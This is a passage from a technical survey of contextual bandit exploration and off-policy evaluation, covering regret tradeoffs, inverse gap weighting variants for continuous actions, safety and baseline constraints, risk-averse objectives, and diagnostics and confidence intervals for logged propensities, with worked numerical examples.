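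Missing the hidden reply loses 0.10 solved problems per round for 0.5% of users, which averages 0.0005 per round, or 50 solved problems over 100,000 rounds. Finding it takes about 100 draws of each of the four other replies in each of the 100 small groups, since nothing learned in one group applies to another. Those 40,000 or so draws lose 0.10 each, or about 4,000 solved problems in total, and if no hidden reply exists, the search gains nothing. A system designed only for low cumulative regret therefore shouldn't search, but one that must reach a simple regret below 0.0005 has to.

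With 200 groups half the size, a missed reply would add half as much regret per round, and the search would add twice as much in total. Halving the simple regret therefore doubles the cumulative regret, because the designer needs the same accuracy in more contexts. Halving a standard error quadruples the cumulative regret.

Without contexts, missing the best action adds the full gap to the regret in every round, so keeping cumulative regret low requires finding that action, just as making a good final choice does. Successive elimination therefore does better than the worst case on both cumulative regret and the regret of the final choice. The conflict that Bubeck and colleagues found between the two in this setting concerns methods whose cumulative regret grows as slowly as possible.

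Li, Ratliff and colleagues (2022, *Instance-optimal PAC Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*) proved a similar result for the number of rounds needed to identify the best policy. Their example has m equally likely contexts, two actions and m policies. The system needs evidence from every context because the policies differ in so few. If the actions differ by Δ in average reward, the system has to draw the worse one about 1/Δ² times in each context, for a total regret of about m/Δ. An algorithm that keeps its regret below √(2cT) on every problem, for some constant c, can draw the worse action that often only once T reaches about m²/(2cΔ²). At Δ = 1 and m = 1,000, the paper's rates give about 145,000 rounds for an algorithm with the best worst-case regret and about 6,900 for one designed to find the best policy, ignoring constant factors.

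These results are consistent with the finding in *Beyond ATE* that a low-regret design doesn't make the final policy worse. With two actions, ω ranges only from 1 to 2, so the tradeoff that Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved amounts to a factor of at most about 1.4. Rates that ignore constants don't show this factor. The example with m policies also has two actions, but its rewards in one context give no information about the rewards in the next, whereas *Beyond ATE* assumes that similar users respond similarly.

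### One simulation with eight actions

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested RAPR at ω = 1 and ω = 4 against uniform sampling, LinUCB and linear Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible linear model at random and takes the best action under that model. The problem had eight actions, contexts with two features, rewards linear in the features plus noise, and 5,000 rounds. They used the reduced width constant of 1 and repeated each run 50 times. The methods ranked as follows.

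| Rank | Cumulative regret | Simple regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | LinUCB | RAPR, ω = 4 and ω = 1 (about equal) |
| 2 | RAPR, ω = 1 | |
| 3 | RAPR, ω = 4 | Uniform sampling |
| 4 | Thompson sampling | LinUCB |
| 5 | Uniform sampling | Thompson sampling |

RAPR earned more than uniform sampling during the run and also left a better final policy, so even a designer who cared only about the final policy would have had no reason to sample uniformly here. LinUCB earned the most during the run but left a worse final policy than uniform sampling did.

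The two settings of ω produced policies of similar value. Krishnamurthy and colleagues take this as a sign that their sets were larger than necessary. The cap on η may be another reason. At ω = 4, η can't exceed 4/3, so the cover bound could fall only from 24 to 18 and the error by at most 13%. A test with ω = 8 and more actions would be more informative about the effect of ω.

This is also a single synthetic problem whose true rewards are linear, so it favours linear methods and doesn't test how RAPR performs under model error. The comparison leaves out inverse gap weighting, the closest alternative.

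### Matching the design to the deployment

According to *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024), practitioners commonly run a bandit algorithm until they have enough data to deploy one action for all future cases. The right amount of exploration then depends on how many cases come after the run. Let M be that number. Suppose the designer will keep A or switch to B, whichever has the higher estimate, and B is truly worse by g. The designer picks B only if the error exceeds g, so the expected loss per later case is g times the probability of such an error. For normally distributed errors, this is largest when g is about 0.75 standard errors, and it then equals 0.17 standard errors. If the system draws each of the four alternatives n times, the total loss is at most about

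0.72 · n + 0.17 · M · √(0.48/n)

The best n is (0.082 · M)^(2/3). For a run of 100,000 rounds this gives:

| Cases after the run | Draws of each alternative | Floor | Regret during the run | Largest expected loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 410 | 0.004 | 290 | 580 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,900 | 0.019 | 1,400 | 2,700 |
| 10,000,000 | 8,700 | 0.087 | 6,300 | 12,600 |

A deployment ten times as long justifies about 4.6 times as many exploratory draws. The floor in the first row is below the 0.0048 needed to compare a thousand policies, so a designer who needs to make such comparisons from the log should use 0.0048 instead.

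If the run is short and the deployment long, the run may have too few rounds to reach the best n. With 20,000 rounds and ten million later cases, even uniform sampling draws each reply only 4,000 times, so the designer should sample uniformly throughout. If the run is long and the log will be little used afterwards, a minimum probability that falls over time is better, with s between 1/4 and 1/2 and a fixed minimum only for the policies that somebody will compare.

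A similar calculation gives a starting value for ω. Under RAPR's bounds, the loss during the run grows as T · √η and the loss after it as M/√η. If the two have similar constants, their sum is smallest at η = M/T, which requires an ω of about 3M/T. For a deployment no longer than the run, the starting value is ω = 1. For one ten times as long, it is ω = 30, or ω = K if there are fewer than 30 actions. An ω above 1 is worth trying only if the model passes the policy-value test and the run is long enough for the sets to shrink, since otherwise the bounds guarantee no gain in simple regret.

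## Actions that cannot or should not have a floor

The probabilities of K actions sum to 1, so a floor shared by all of them cannot exceed 1/K. With five replies, the floor can be as high as 0.2. A news site with 10,000 articles can guarantee each one a probability of at most 0.0001, or about 10 appearances in 100,000 rounds. If a policy always shows the same article and that article succeeds half the time, the estimate of the policy's success rate from those rounds has a standard error of 0.22.

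A floor is impossible when actions are continuous. Suppose the support system also chooses a delay of 0 to 60 minutes before sending a follow-up message. If it draws the delay uniformly, the probability of exactly 17 minutes is zero, so no record will match the policy "follow up after exactly 17 minutes".

### Comparing only with spread-out policies

The usual solution is to compare the system only with policies that are slightly random. The designer chooses a reference distribution over actions, such as the uniform distribution over the hour, and a number h between 0 and 1. A policy qualifies if its density relative to the reference is at most 1/h, so it never makes any group of actions more than 1/h times as likely as the reference does. At h = 0.05, the limit is 20. A policy that picks a time uniformly at random between 15 and 18 minutes qualifies, because that window is 5% of the hour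 and the density inside it is 20, but a policy that always picks exactly 17 minutes does not.

Smoothed regret measures the loss against the best qualifying policy:

smoothed regret = Σₜ [ best average reward of any distribution with density at most 1/h − average reward of the sampling rule ]

In each context, the best qualifying policy draws uniformly from the best 5% of actions. The quantity 1/h replaces K, the number of actions. If the system samples delays uniformly, every three-minute window has a cover of 20, as if there were 20 actions. With a uniform reference over K actions and h = 1/K, smoothed regret equals ordinary regret. Krishnamurthy and colleagues extend RAPR to continuous actions in the same way, by restricting it to "slightly randomized" policies that draw uniformly from small sets of actions.

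The disadvantage of smoothed regret is that it uses a weaker benchmark. Suppose one of the 10,000 articles succeeds 60% of the time and all the others 50%. At h = 0.01, the benchmark draws from the best 100 articles and succeeds 50.1% of the time. A system with no smoothed regret could therefore average almost 0.10 fewer successes per round than one that always showed the best article. A smaller h makes the benchmark stricter, but the regret bound grows in proportion to 1/√h.

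### How the favourite action spoils the log

Zhu and Mineiro adapted inverse gap weighting to smoothed regret in 2022. Their rule, SmoothIGW, gives each action a density of

1 / (1 + γh · gap)

and puts the leftover probability on the model's favourite. With five replies this is harmless, since the favourite has an ordinary probability that the system can record. With continuous actions, all of the leftover probability falls on a single point, such as 16 minutes and 12 seconds. Rucker, Zhu and Mineiro (2023), in *Infinite Action Contextual Bandits with Reusable Data Exhaust*, point out that this draw has no usable importance weight. The weight is the evaluated policy's density divided by the sampling rule's density, and a point with positive probability has no finite density. An analyst can give these rounds a weight of zero without biasing the estimate, but then they contribute no evidence.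 The share of such rounds grows as γ rises. In the experiments, it passed 80% by round 1,000.

Their own rule, CappedIGW, avoids the favourite altogether. It uses a density of

(κ/h) / (1 + γ · max(0, β − f̂(x,a)))

Every action with a predicted reward of at least β gets the same, highest density, and the density falls as the prediction drops below β. The rule therefore measures gaps from β instead of from the favourite's prediction. The constant κ replaces the leftover probability and makes the total probability equal 1.

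Suppose the model predicts a success rate of 0.50 for delays between 15 and 18 minutes and 0.30 for all other delays. With h = 0.05, γ = 1,000 and β chosen so that κ = 1, the two rules compare as follows.

| | SmoothIGW | CappedIGW |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the single favourite delay | 0.86 | 0 |
| Probability of the rest of the 15–18 minute window | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Probability of all other delays | 0.09 | 0.09 |
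| Predicted loss per round | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| Cover of "a random time between 15 and 18 minutes" | 20 | 1.1 |

The predicted losses are nearly equal, but CappedIGW gives about 18 times as much evidence about the model's top-ranked policy. It also keeps a floor. For predictions between 0 and 1, the density is at least 1/(1 + γh), which is 0.02 here, so any three-minute window gets at least 0.1% of the draws. With a uniform reference over K actions and h = 1/K, each action's probability is at least 1/(K + γ), the familiar floor.

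CappedIGW requires more computation. It finds β by drawing sample actions from the reference and checking their predictions. In a test with 1/h = 20, this took between 123 and 227 draws per decision, compared with 13,496 for a simpler procedure with a guaranteed stopping time. CappedIGW then draws actions from the reference and accepts each with probability 1/(1 + γ · max(0, β − f̂)), which takes κ/h tries on average. However, it never has to search a continuous range of actions for the one with the highest prediction.

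Rucker and colleagues compared CappedIGW and SmoothIGW on 20 regression datasets. The system guessed a number between 0 and 1, and its loss was the distance to the true value. During the run, CappedIGW did slightly better on 14 datasets and SmoothIGW on one, with five ties. They then trained more complex models on each rule's log, as a company might do after a trial. On 12 of the 20, models trained on the CappedIGW log had significantly lower loss.

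The logs in these experiments recorded each density as if κ were 1, although the settings allowed values up to 4. Where κ is 4, the recorded density is a quarter of the true one, so the weight is four times too large. This may do little harm in training, but a success rate of 0.5 could be estimated as 2. A designer who wants to estimate policy values should estimate κ from extra reference draws and store the corrected density.

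CappedIGW made the log more useful with almost no increase in regret. Rucker and colleagues attribute this to waste in the older method and expect that, in general, making a log more useful will increase regret.

### Balancing reward and coverage in each context

CappedIGW relies on a regression method that updates after every round. Qin and Zhang offer a framework that works with batch regression and covers short lists of actions, linear models and smoothed regret. For each context, it chooses the distribution p that minimises

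max over q of [ f̂(q) − f̂(p) + coverage(p,q)/γ ]

where f̂(q) is the predicted average reward of drawing from q, and q ranges over the distributions in the benchmark. The difference in predicted reward pushes p towards the model's favourite. The coverage term penalises p for collecting too little evidence about q.

Coverage asks how far two candidate reward functions could disagree about q while nearly agreeing on the data from p. It is the largest value, over all pairs of candidates g and g′, of

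(average of g − g′ under q)² / (ε + average of (g − g′)² under p)

where ε is a small constant. If every candidate gives C and D the same reward as each other, draws of C are also evidence about D. With ε = 0, the coverage of D is then 1/(p(C) + p(D)), which is finite even if the system never draws D. The inverse propensity estimate for "always D" has no such help, because it doesn't assume that the candidates are right.

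Qin and Zhang prove that computing this coverage is intractable in general, so they use upper bounds on it. For a short list of actions, the bound is the sum of q(a)/p(a), which is infinite if q gives positive probability to an action that has zero probability under p. For linear models, it is the earlier quantity bᵀG⁻¹b. For smoothed regret, it is 1/h times the average of q/p under the reference distribution, with q and p written as densities.

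The effective number of actions, Kₑ, is K for a short list, d for a linear model with d features, and 1/h for smoothed regret. The smallest achievable value of the objective is Kₑ/γ. For a short list, it can't be lower because setting q = p cancels the predicted rewards and leaves a sum of K terms, each equal to 1.

Two guarantees follow. Write shortfall(q) for how far q's predicted reward lies below the best in the benchmark. The objective is then

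shortfall(p) + max over q of [ coverage(p,q)/γ − shortfall(q) ]

Neither part can be negative, since the model's favourite has a shortfall of 0. Each part is therefore at most Kₑ/γ, which gives

shortfall(p) ≤ Kₑ/γ

coverage(p,q) ≤ Kₑ + γ · shortfall(q) for every q

Inverse gap weighting satisfies the same kind of bound on cover. For a short list, the solution is in fact the variant with probabilities 1/(λ + γ · gap). For smoothed regret, it is a density of

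1 / max(h, λ + γh · gap)

where λ makes the total equal 1. A little algebra shows that this is CappedIGW with κ exactly 1, so the numbers in the table apply to both.

**Under model error.** If some candidate is within u of the truth everywhere, regret is at most of order

√(Kₑ · T · L) + u√Kₑ · T

up to logarithms, where L is the logarithm of the number of candidates divided by the failure probability. For smoothed regret the price is u/√h per round. A typical h of 0.05 and an error of 0.01 give 0.045 per round, and an error of 0.05 gives 0.22, more than the whole gap between good and bad delays in the example. For the 10,000 articles, an error of 0.01 gives a price of 1.0 under ordinary regret, which is no guarantee at all, and 0.1 at h = 0.01.

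The designer has to know the model error u, because γ must stop rising at about √Kₑ/u. For the delays with u = 0.05, this limit is 89, and the density never falls below 0.18. If u is unknown, this guarantee doesn't apply, and the designer needs one of the methods for unknown error.

Qin and Zhang also allow for changes during the run. If an adversary corrupts the rewards in up to C rounds, the bound has C as well as L under the square root. If the frequency of each context stays within a factor A of its frequency under a fixed distribution, the bound grows by a factor of A^1.5, or 2.8 at A = 2. The reference can depend on the context. For a language model, it could be the model's own distribution over answers to a prompt, so there is no need to count all possible answers.

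### Actions that can do harm

When the list of actions is short, a floor is always possible but may be unacceptable. A floor of p over T rounds means about pT trials of the worst action. At p = 0.02, the support system offers E to 2,000 users. Suppose E tells users to reset their device, and one in a hundred loses data as a result. About 20 people then lose data in order to measure how E performs. A smaller floor reduces this number in proportion, but at 0.0048, the minimum for comparing a thousand policies, about five people still lose data.

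The simplest remedy is to remove the action before the draw and apply the sampling rule to the rest. The AdaCB rule of Foster and colleagues does this, but only after the data has ruled the action out, so users must try it first. The designer has to exclude a harmful action beforehand, using knowledge from outside the log. Removing E from the support system at γ = 100 gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.720, 0.167, 0.071 and 0.042, and lowers the predicted loss from 0.026 to 0.019 per round.

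Removing E leaves the log with no evidence about "always E", just as it had none about D under the greedy rule. For a policy that uses E only sometimes, the log still gives a range. If a policy offers E to 5% of users and A, with a success rate of 0.50, to everyone else, the estimate is about 0.475. Since E's success rate among those users must lie between 0 and 1, the true value lies between 0.475 and 0.525. More data does not narrow this range, and a reward model could do so only with predictions for E that nobody can check. A designer can keep the range small by removing E only in the contexts where it is dangerous.

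The logged propensities must also account for the removal. If a safety filter replaces E with A after the draw, users see A with probability 0.728 + 0.022 = 0.750, so the log should record that as A's propensity.

### Keeping the total above a baseline

Companies often have a policy in production that they trust. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) studied how to explore while keeping total revenue above a fixed baseline at every point in the run. They proved a lower bound showing that their algorithm for random rewards is almost optimal. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extended this to contexts and linear rewards, and let the system fall short of the baseline by at most a chosen fraction α. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) explains that playing the baseline builds up a budget that allows exploration later.

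Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, combined the constraint with inverse gap weighting. They count costs, which for the support system are unsolved problems. In each round, the algorithm:

1. draws an action by inverse gap weighting;
2. adds up the predicted cost of this action, the predicted cost of the earlier exploratory rounds, the known cost of the earlier baseline rounds and an allowance for prediction error;
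3. takes the drawn action if the sum is at most 1 + α times what the baseline alone would have cost so far, and otherwise takes the baseline action.

The allowance is 16√(m · (S + ln(4/δ))), where m is the number of exploratory rounds so far and S is an upper bound on the regression's total squared error.

With "always A" as the baseline, a failure rate of 0.50 and α = 0.05, each round adds 0.025 failures to the budget. For S = 10 and δ = 0.05, the allowance is about 61 failures after one exploratory round, so the system has to play A about 2,400 times before it may explore again. Over 100,000 rounds, it could explore in about 1,600. It would draw D about 200 times, and the standard error for "always D" would be about 0.04, compared with 0.009 for the unconstrained rule at γ = 100. In the other 98,400 rounds, A has a probability of 1, so those rounds provide no evidence about any other reply.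 A designer could use a smaller allowance but would risk breaking the constraint.

The regret bound prices the constraint in a separate term, of order

K · (S + ln(8/δ)) / ( αy · (Δ + αy) )

where y is the baseline's lowest cost in any round and Δ is the smallest amount by which the baseline is worse than the best action. When the baseline is already nearly the best, halving α quadruples the term. When the baseline is clearly worse, halving α only about doubles it. The term barely grows with the length of the run, so a long enough run eventually makes up for a slow start.

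A baseline constraint limits the total cost but not the harm to any one person. The system can use its saved budget on E, and data loss counts against that budget only if the designer has included it in the cost.

### A separate budget for harm

*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) gives each action a cost separate from its reward and limits the expected cost per round. Earlier methods of this kind limited only the sum of the overshoots and undershoots, so a system could exceed its budget in half of the rounds and stay below it in the rest. Pandit and colleagues count only the overshoots. In each round, their algorithm subtracts each action's predicted cost, multiplied by a weight, from its score, then applies inverse gap weighting. It uses the smallest weight that brings the predicted cost within the budget, which is zero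 if no correction is needed.

Suppose the budget is 10 cases of data loss in 100,000 rounds, or 0.0001 per round. At γ = 100, ordinary inverse gap weighting offers E with probability 0.022, which gives 22 expected cases. A weight of 55 on data loss widens E's gap from 0.40 to 0.95, which lowers its probability to 0.01 and the expected number of cases to 10.

The guarantee is much weaker than this calculation, because the system has to learn the costs. Total overshoot is at most of order √(KTS), which is about 2,200 here, while the budget is 10. The bound is therefore useful for frequent, moderate costs, such as discomfort in a heated building, but not for rare disasters. In simulations with a quadrotor and a building, overshoot was six to nine times lower than with two earlier kinds of method.

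Pandit and colleagues note that methods with no violations rely on an action already known to be safe. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) use such knowledge for systems that make many decisions in a row. Their algorithm follows a new policy until the cost so far, plus a pessimistic forecast of the cost to come, would exceed the safety budget, and then switches to a known conservative policy. They prove that every learning episode stays within the budget with high probability. The proof assumes that the conservative policy is safe under every model of the environment considered plausible at the start, and that the true environment is among those models.

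### Aversion to bad outcomes

RAPR's risk adjustment η guards against overlooking the action with the highest average reward. Risk-averse objectives instead change which action counts as best, by giving bad outcomes more weight. Saux (2022), in *Risk-aware linear bandits with convex loss*, names two common ones and suggests healthcare and agriculture as uses:

- Mean-variance subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average reward.
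- Conditional value at risk is the average reward in the worst cases, such as the worst 20%.

Suppose a new reply F always solves part of the problem and earns 0.45, while A solves everything half the time and nothing otherwise. A has the higher average reward, 0.50, so raising η would only make RAPR draw F more often before recommending A. But A's reward has a variance of 0.25, while F's has none. A mean-variance criterion, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, therefore ranks F higher once that multiple exceeds 0.2. F also does better in the worst 20% of cases, where it earns 0.45 and A earns 0.

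Saux works with measures that a system can learn by minimising a suitable loss. One is the expectile, the result of a least-squares fit that weights positive and negative errors differently. If rewards below the fitted value have weight 0.6 and rewards above it have weight 0.4, A's expectile is 0.40 and F's is 0.45. Saux's algorithm is optimistic, like RegCB, so its log has missing support.

*Conditionally Risk-Averse Contextual Bandits* (2022) comes closer to exploration with a floor. It combines the expectile with an online regression method and a reference distribution over actions, which is also used to define smoothed regret. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) learns from data already collected. It uses importance weights, and its error bounds contain the same 1/p factor as ordinary off-policy estimates. Neither paper uses RAPR's risk adjustment. The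 2022 paper predates conformal arm sets, and the 2026 paper takes the sampling rule as given.

A designer can still explore with RAPR and choose the final policy by a risk-averse measure. Inverse propensity weights estimate how often a policy's reward falls below any given level, and therefore how low its worst rewards are. The estimates of the worst rewards use less data. With a floor of 0.02, a reply comes up about 2,000 times in 100,000 rounds, and only about 100 of those records belong to its worst 5%.

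## Analysing the log after the run

A wrong propensity biases every estimate that uses it, so an analyst should test the log before comparing policies.

### Checking the weights

If the propensities are right, the weights 1{a = π(x)}/p in the inverse propensity estimate have an expected value of 1 for every policy, because an action with probability p has a weight of 1/p in a share p of the rounds. The mean weight in a finite log varies by chance. For "always D" at p = 0.04 and 100,000 rounds, it has a standard error of √((1/0.04 − 1)/100,000) = 0.015, so a mean of 1.02 is unremarkable but 1.10 points to a fault.

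No weight can exceed one over the floor. With a floor of 0.02, any weight above 50 means the logged probability isn't the one the system used.

The effective sample size shows how much evidence the log holds about a policy:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

With a constant propensity, the effective sample size is about equal to the number of matching records. In the earlier example, the system draws B with probability 0.1 for 50,000 rounds and 0.001 for the next 50,000. B then appears about 5,050 times, but the effective sample size is only about 200, because about 50 records from the second half have a weight of 1,000 each.

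The next table shows how typical faults affect the mean weight. The first three rows assume inverse gap weighting at γ = 100 and the earlier safety filter, which replaces E with A after the draw.

| Fault | Mean weight |
|---|---|
| The log shows A with E's propensity, 0.022 | 2.0 for "always A", 0 for "always E" |
| The log shows A with its propensity before the filter, 0.728 | 1.03 for "always A", 0 for "always E" |
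| The log still shows E, with 0.022 | 1 for both |
| A softmax rule clips E's probability from 0.00018 to 0.02, and the log holds the unclipped value | about 109 for "always E" |

The 1.03 in the second row is roughly 15 standard errors from 1, since the standard error for A is about 0.002. The clipping fault also produces weights above 5,000 and an estimated success rate of about 11 for E.

The mean weight can't reveal the fault in the third row because the draws are consistent with the propensities. The rewards, however, come from A, so the estimate for "always E" is about 0.50 instead of 0.10. The MSN log with its locked articles had a similar problem. To find such a fault, the analyst has to compare the logged action with a separate record of what users saw.

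Analysts should also compute the mean weight for each day, because a short fault barely changes the average over the whole run. Suppose an outage leaves phones using an old schedule, drawn with a 0.5 probability of sending a prompt, while the log records the newer probability of 0.8. On those days the mean weight is about 0.63 for "always send" and 2.5 for "never send".

The check loses power as propensities fall. At 0.0048, the standard error of the mean weight is 0.046, so a 5% error in the propensity would go unnoticed. Guo and Xu estimate a policy's value by dividing each action's weighted rewards by its mean weight. This removes some noise, but it also hides any error that multiplies all of an action's weights by the same factor, so the check should come before the division.

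### Correct weights and unreliable intervals

A 95% confidence interval usually runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. This assumes that the estimates from many repetitions of the run would follow a normal distribution. Correct weights guarantee that the estimates are right on average, but not that they are normally distributed.

The spread of an estimate depends on the propensities, which in an adaptive run depend on early luck. If some runs settle on a probability of 0.01 for an action and others on 0.99, the estimates vary widely in the first group and hardly at all in the second. Across all runs, the estimates then follow a mixture of a wide and a narrow distribution, which isn't normal.

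Guo and Xu produced such a split with LinUCB. Their problem has two equally likely contexts, x = −4 and x = 1, and two actions. In both contexts, the good action has an average reward of 1/2 and the poor one has 1/12. LinUCB's model predicts a reward of θ · x for each action, a straight line through zero, so it can't represent a constant nonzero reward. The fitted slope θ therefore depends on the contexts in which the system tried the action. Data from x = 1 raise it, and data from x = −4 lower it.

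Ignoring LinUCB's uncertainty bonus, which shrinks during the run, two patterns sustain themselves:

| | Slope of the good action | Slope of the poor action | Choice at x = −4 | Choice at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good action tried mostly at x = 1 | 0.41 | −0.02 | poor | good |
| Good action tried mostly at x = −4 | −0.12 | 0.07 | good | poor |

In the first pattern, the model predicts −1.65 for the good action and 0.08 for the poor one at x = −4, so LinUCB avoids the good action there and never collects the data that would correct the slope. Either way, the system takes the poor action in about half of the rounds and earns about 0.29 per round instead of 0.50.

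Guo and Xu ran LinUCB 2,500 times for 10,000 steps each, with a minimum probability of 0.01 for both actions. Across runs, the probability of choosing the good action at x = −4 clustered around two values. The estimates of the best-fitting slope were correct on average but far from normally distributed. Extreme weights did not cause this, because the minimum probability kept the weights to at most 100. The system tried the good action at x = −4 about 50 times in some runs and about 4,950 times in others, so the standard error of its estimated reward there differed by a factor of about ten. When the system chose actions at random, the estimates were normally distributed.

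### Doubly robust scores and adaptive weights

One remedy is to change the analysis. Instead of weighted rewards, the analyst averages doubly robust scores, in which the weighted reward only corrects a model's prediction:

score = f̂(x,π(x)) + (1{a = π(x)}/p) · (r − f̂(x,a))

On average, the correction equals f − f̂ at the policy's action, so the score is unbiased even if the model is wrong. The analyst has to fit the model for each round on earlier rounds only, since otherwise the model would be fitted to the reward it is supposed to predict.

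A poor model can still reduce the noise. In the earlier test on reply D, with a true rate of 0.55 and a probability of 0.04, the standard error is 0.0116 for the plain inverse propensity estimate and 0.0088 for the doubly robust estimate with the wrong prediction of 0.30. With a perfect prediction, the doubly robust standard error would be 0.0079.

The other change is to give the rounds unequal weights in the average. Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, explain why the usual choice is one over each score's standard deviation. The limit theorems for adaptive data need every term to contribute about the same variance. Without contexts, the standard deviation is roughly proportional to 1/√p, so the extra weight is proportional to √p. For reply B, with probabilities of 0.1 and then 0.001, the choice of weights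 matters a great deal:

| Extra weight on each round | Standard error for "always B" |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.049 |
| Proportional to √p | 0.013 |
| Proportional to p | 0.010 |

Weights proportional to p give the most precise estimates here, but the total variance then depends on the sum of the propensities. That sum depends on chance results early in the run, so the estimates may again not be normally distributed. With weights proportional to √p, each round contributes the same variance however the run goes.

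According to Whitehouse and colleagues, Hadad and colleagues developed intervals of this kind for bandits without contexts in 2021, and Zhan and colleagues extended them to contexts the same year. Contexts make the problem harder because a round's standard deviation then depends on the propensities in all contexts, not only the observed one. Bibaut and colleagues estimate this standard deviation from earlier records. These guarantees for contexts require floors that fall no faster than about t^(−1/2), or t^(−1/3) for Bibaut's variance estimate. According to Guo and Xu, the method of Zhan and colleagues also assumes some stability in the sampling rule.

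### Sampling rules that settle down

Guo and Xu's remedy is to choose a sampling rule whose probabilities settle. Their condition, which they call scaled inverse-propensity convergence, requires that for each action a there is a fixed sequence rₜ and a fixed function ρ such that

rₜ / pₜ(a|x) − ρ(a,x) → 0

on average over contexts and runs. The sequence rₜ allows for planned changes in the probability. If the support system draws B with probability 0.2 · t^(−1/4), then rₜ = t^(−1/4) and ρ = 5. Reply A, which it draws most of the time, can have rₜ = 1. LinUCB fails the condition in the example because 1/p at x = −4 ends near 1 in some runs and near 100 in others.

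If the condition holds, along with some technical requirements, the inverse propensity estimates are normal in the limit, and the analyst can compute their standard errors from the log without a correct reward model. When the floor and rₜ both fall as t^(−s), the theorem covers any s from 0 up to, but not including, 1. At s = 1 the standard error no longer shrinks. Values just below 1 are useless in practice, because halving the confidence interval takes about a million times as many rounds at s = 0.9, compared with 4 times as many at s = 0 and 16 times as many at s = 1/2.

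Guo and Xu proved that if one action is strictly best, versions of ε-greedy, an uncertainty-bonus rule and Thompson sampling that ignore the context meet the condition with minimum probabilities that fall as t^(−s), for s between 0 and 1. These rules have no model of reward across contexts that could be wrong.

For rules that use the context, the analysis requires a fixed floor and probabilities that change smoothly with the predictions, as in a clipped softmax. If the softmax temperature is high enough, the fitted model provably converges to a fixed limit, though that limit may not be correct. A small change in the model then causes a smaller change in the probabilities, and hence in the data for the next fit, so disturbances die out. Under LinUCB, a small change in the model can move a probability from 0.01 to 0.99.

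The temperature in the proof is far too high for practical use. With five actions, a single context, yes-or-no rewards and a floor of 0.02, the sufficient condition is a temperature of about 600,000, which makes softmax sampling almost uniform. Guo and Xu used a temperature of 1 in their simulations, and the intervals worked even though the proof doesn't apply there.

Smoothness also affects how to clip. If the whole excess comes from the most likely action, as in the earlier softmax example, the probabilities jump by 0.03 when A and B swap ranks. Guo and Xu avoid this jump by subtracting the same amount from every probability above the floor, which gives 0.538 for A, 0.357 for B and 0.064 for C.

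They don't analyse inverse gap weighting. In its simpler form, the action probabilities jump when two actions tie, so they might not settle if the final model predicts equal rewards for A and B. The version that applies 1/(λ + γ · gap) to every action avoids this jump. A designer who plans to compute confidence intervals has good reason to use that version, and to stop raising γ once the minimum probability is as low as planned.

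### Coverage in simulations and in HeartSteps V1

Coverage is the share of repeated runs in which the interval contains the true value. Guo and Xu measured it in five simulated environments in which linear models were wrong, either because the rewards were non-linear or because the system saw only noisy versions of the contexts. Four rules collected 10,000 rounds each, in 2,500 runs:

- uniform sampling
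- softmax on a ridge regression (a least-squares fit that shrinks its coefficients), with a floor of 0.05
- softmax on a model updated by gradient steps, with a floor of 0.05
- ε-greedy without contexts, with a floor of 1/√(t + 1)

When the target was the best linear approximation to the rewards, the 95% intervals covered it in 93% to 95% of runs for the first three rules. The falling floor's intervals covered the target somewhat too rarely in two environments and too often in a third, where they were very wide. The variance of its estimates was ten to a hundred times that of the other rules in two environments, but the smallest of all in two others.

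Guo and Xu also estimated the value of a fixed policy from the ridge softmax data and compared their method with the adaptively weighted doubly robust estimators of Bibaut and Zhan. All three methods had coverage close to the target. Guo and Xu's simpler estimate had lower variance in two environments and about the same variance in the other three. With a floor of 0.05, there is little for adaptive weights to correct, so this comparison doesn't show how the methods rank when propensities are very small.

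The last test used data from HeartSteps V1, a 42-day trial with 37 participants that preceded HeartSteps V2. Guo and Xu pooled all the decision points and drew 10,000 of them at random, with replacement. They simulated the step counts with a linear model fitted to the real outcomes, and gave the sampling rule a noisy measure of each participant's recent burden from suggestions. They then estimated how this burden affects the benefit of another suggestion. Every rule except uniform sampling had a fixed minimum probability of 0.2. Over 2,000 runs, the 95% intervals covered the true value 94.6% of the time for uniform sampling, 94.6% and 95.1% for the two softmax rules, and 94.7% for ε-greedy. Coverage stayed between 94.7% and 95.6% as the noise in the burden measure increased fivefold.

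These figures support the method, but only under favourable conditions. The simulation drew decision points independently, whereas a real participant's days are related. It also ran for 10,000 rounds with a floor of 0.2, which gives at least 2,000 draws of each action. One part of the standard error was calculated from the true contexts, which a real trial doesn't observe, though the paper gives a version for real data.

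### Shrinking the largest weights

Some estimators accept a small bias so that a few huge weights can't dominate the result. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, list many of them. Weight clipping replaces every weight above a limit M with M. Logarithmic smoothing replaces each weighted reward z with

(1/λ) · log(1 + λz)

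For λ = 0.001, this leaves a weighted reward of 2 almost unchanged and reduces one of 1,000 to 693. Implicit exploration adds a constant to every propensity before dividing the reward by the sum.

In the earlier case, 1% of users run an outdated version. The system offers D to them with probability 0.001 and to everyone else with probability 0.5. If D solves 55% of problems, the estimates from 100,000 rounds compare as follows.

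| Estimator of "always D" | Bias | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity | 0 | 0.0079 | 0.0079 |
| Weights clipped at 200 | −0.0044 | 0.0032 | 0.0054 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 0.001 | −0.0022 | 0.0059 | 0.0063 |

Clipping reduces the typical error by about a third, but an ordinary 95% interval around the clipped estimate would cover the true value only about 72% of the time, because the bias is 1.4 standard errors. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bias is at most the average over contexts of max(0, 1 − M · p), which is 0.008 here. Adding 0.008 to the upper end of the interval restores the coverage.

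Behnamnia and colleagues' own estimator shrinks all the weighted rewards together:

(1/λ) · log( average of exp(λz) ), with λ below 0

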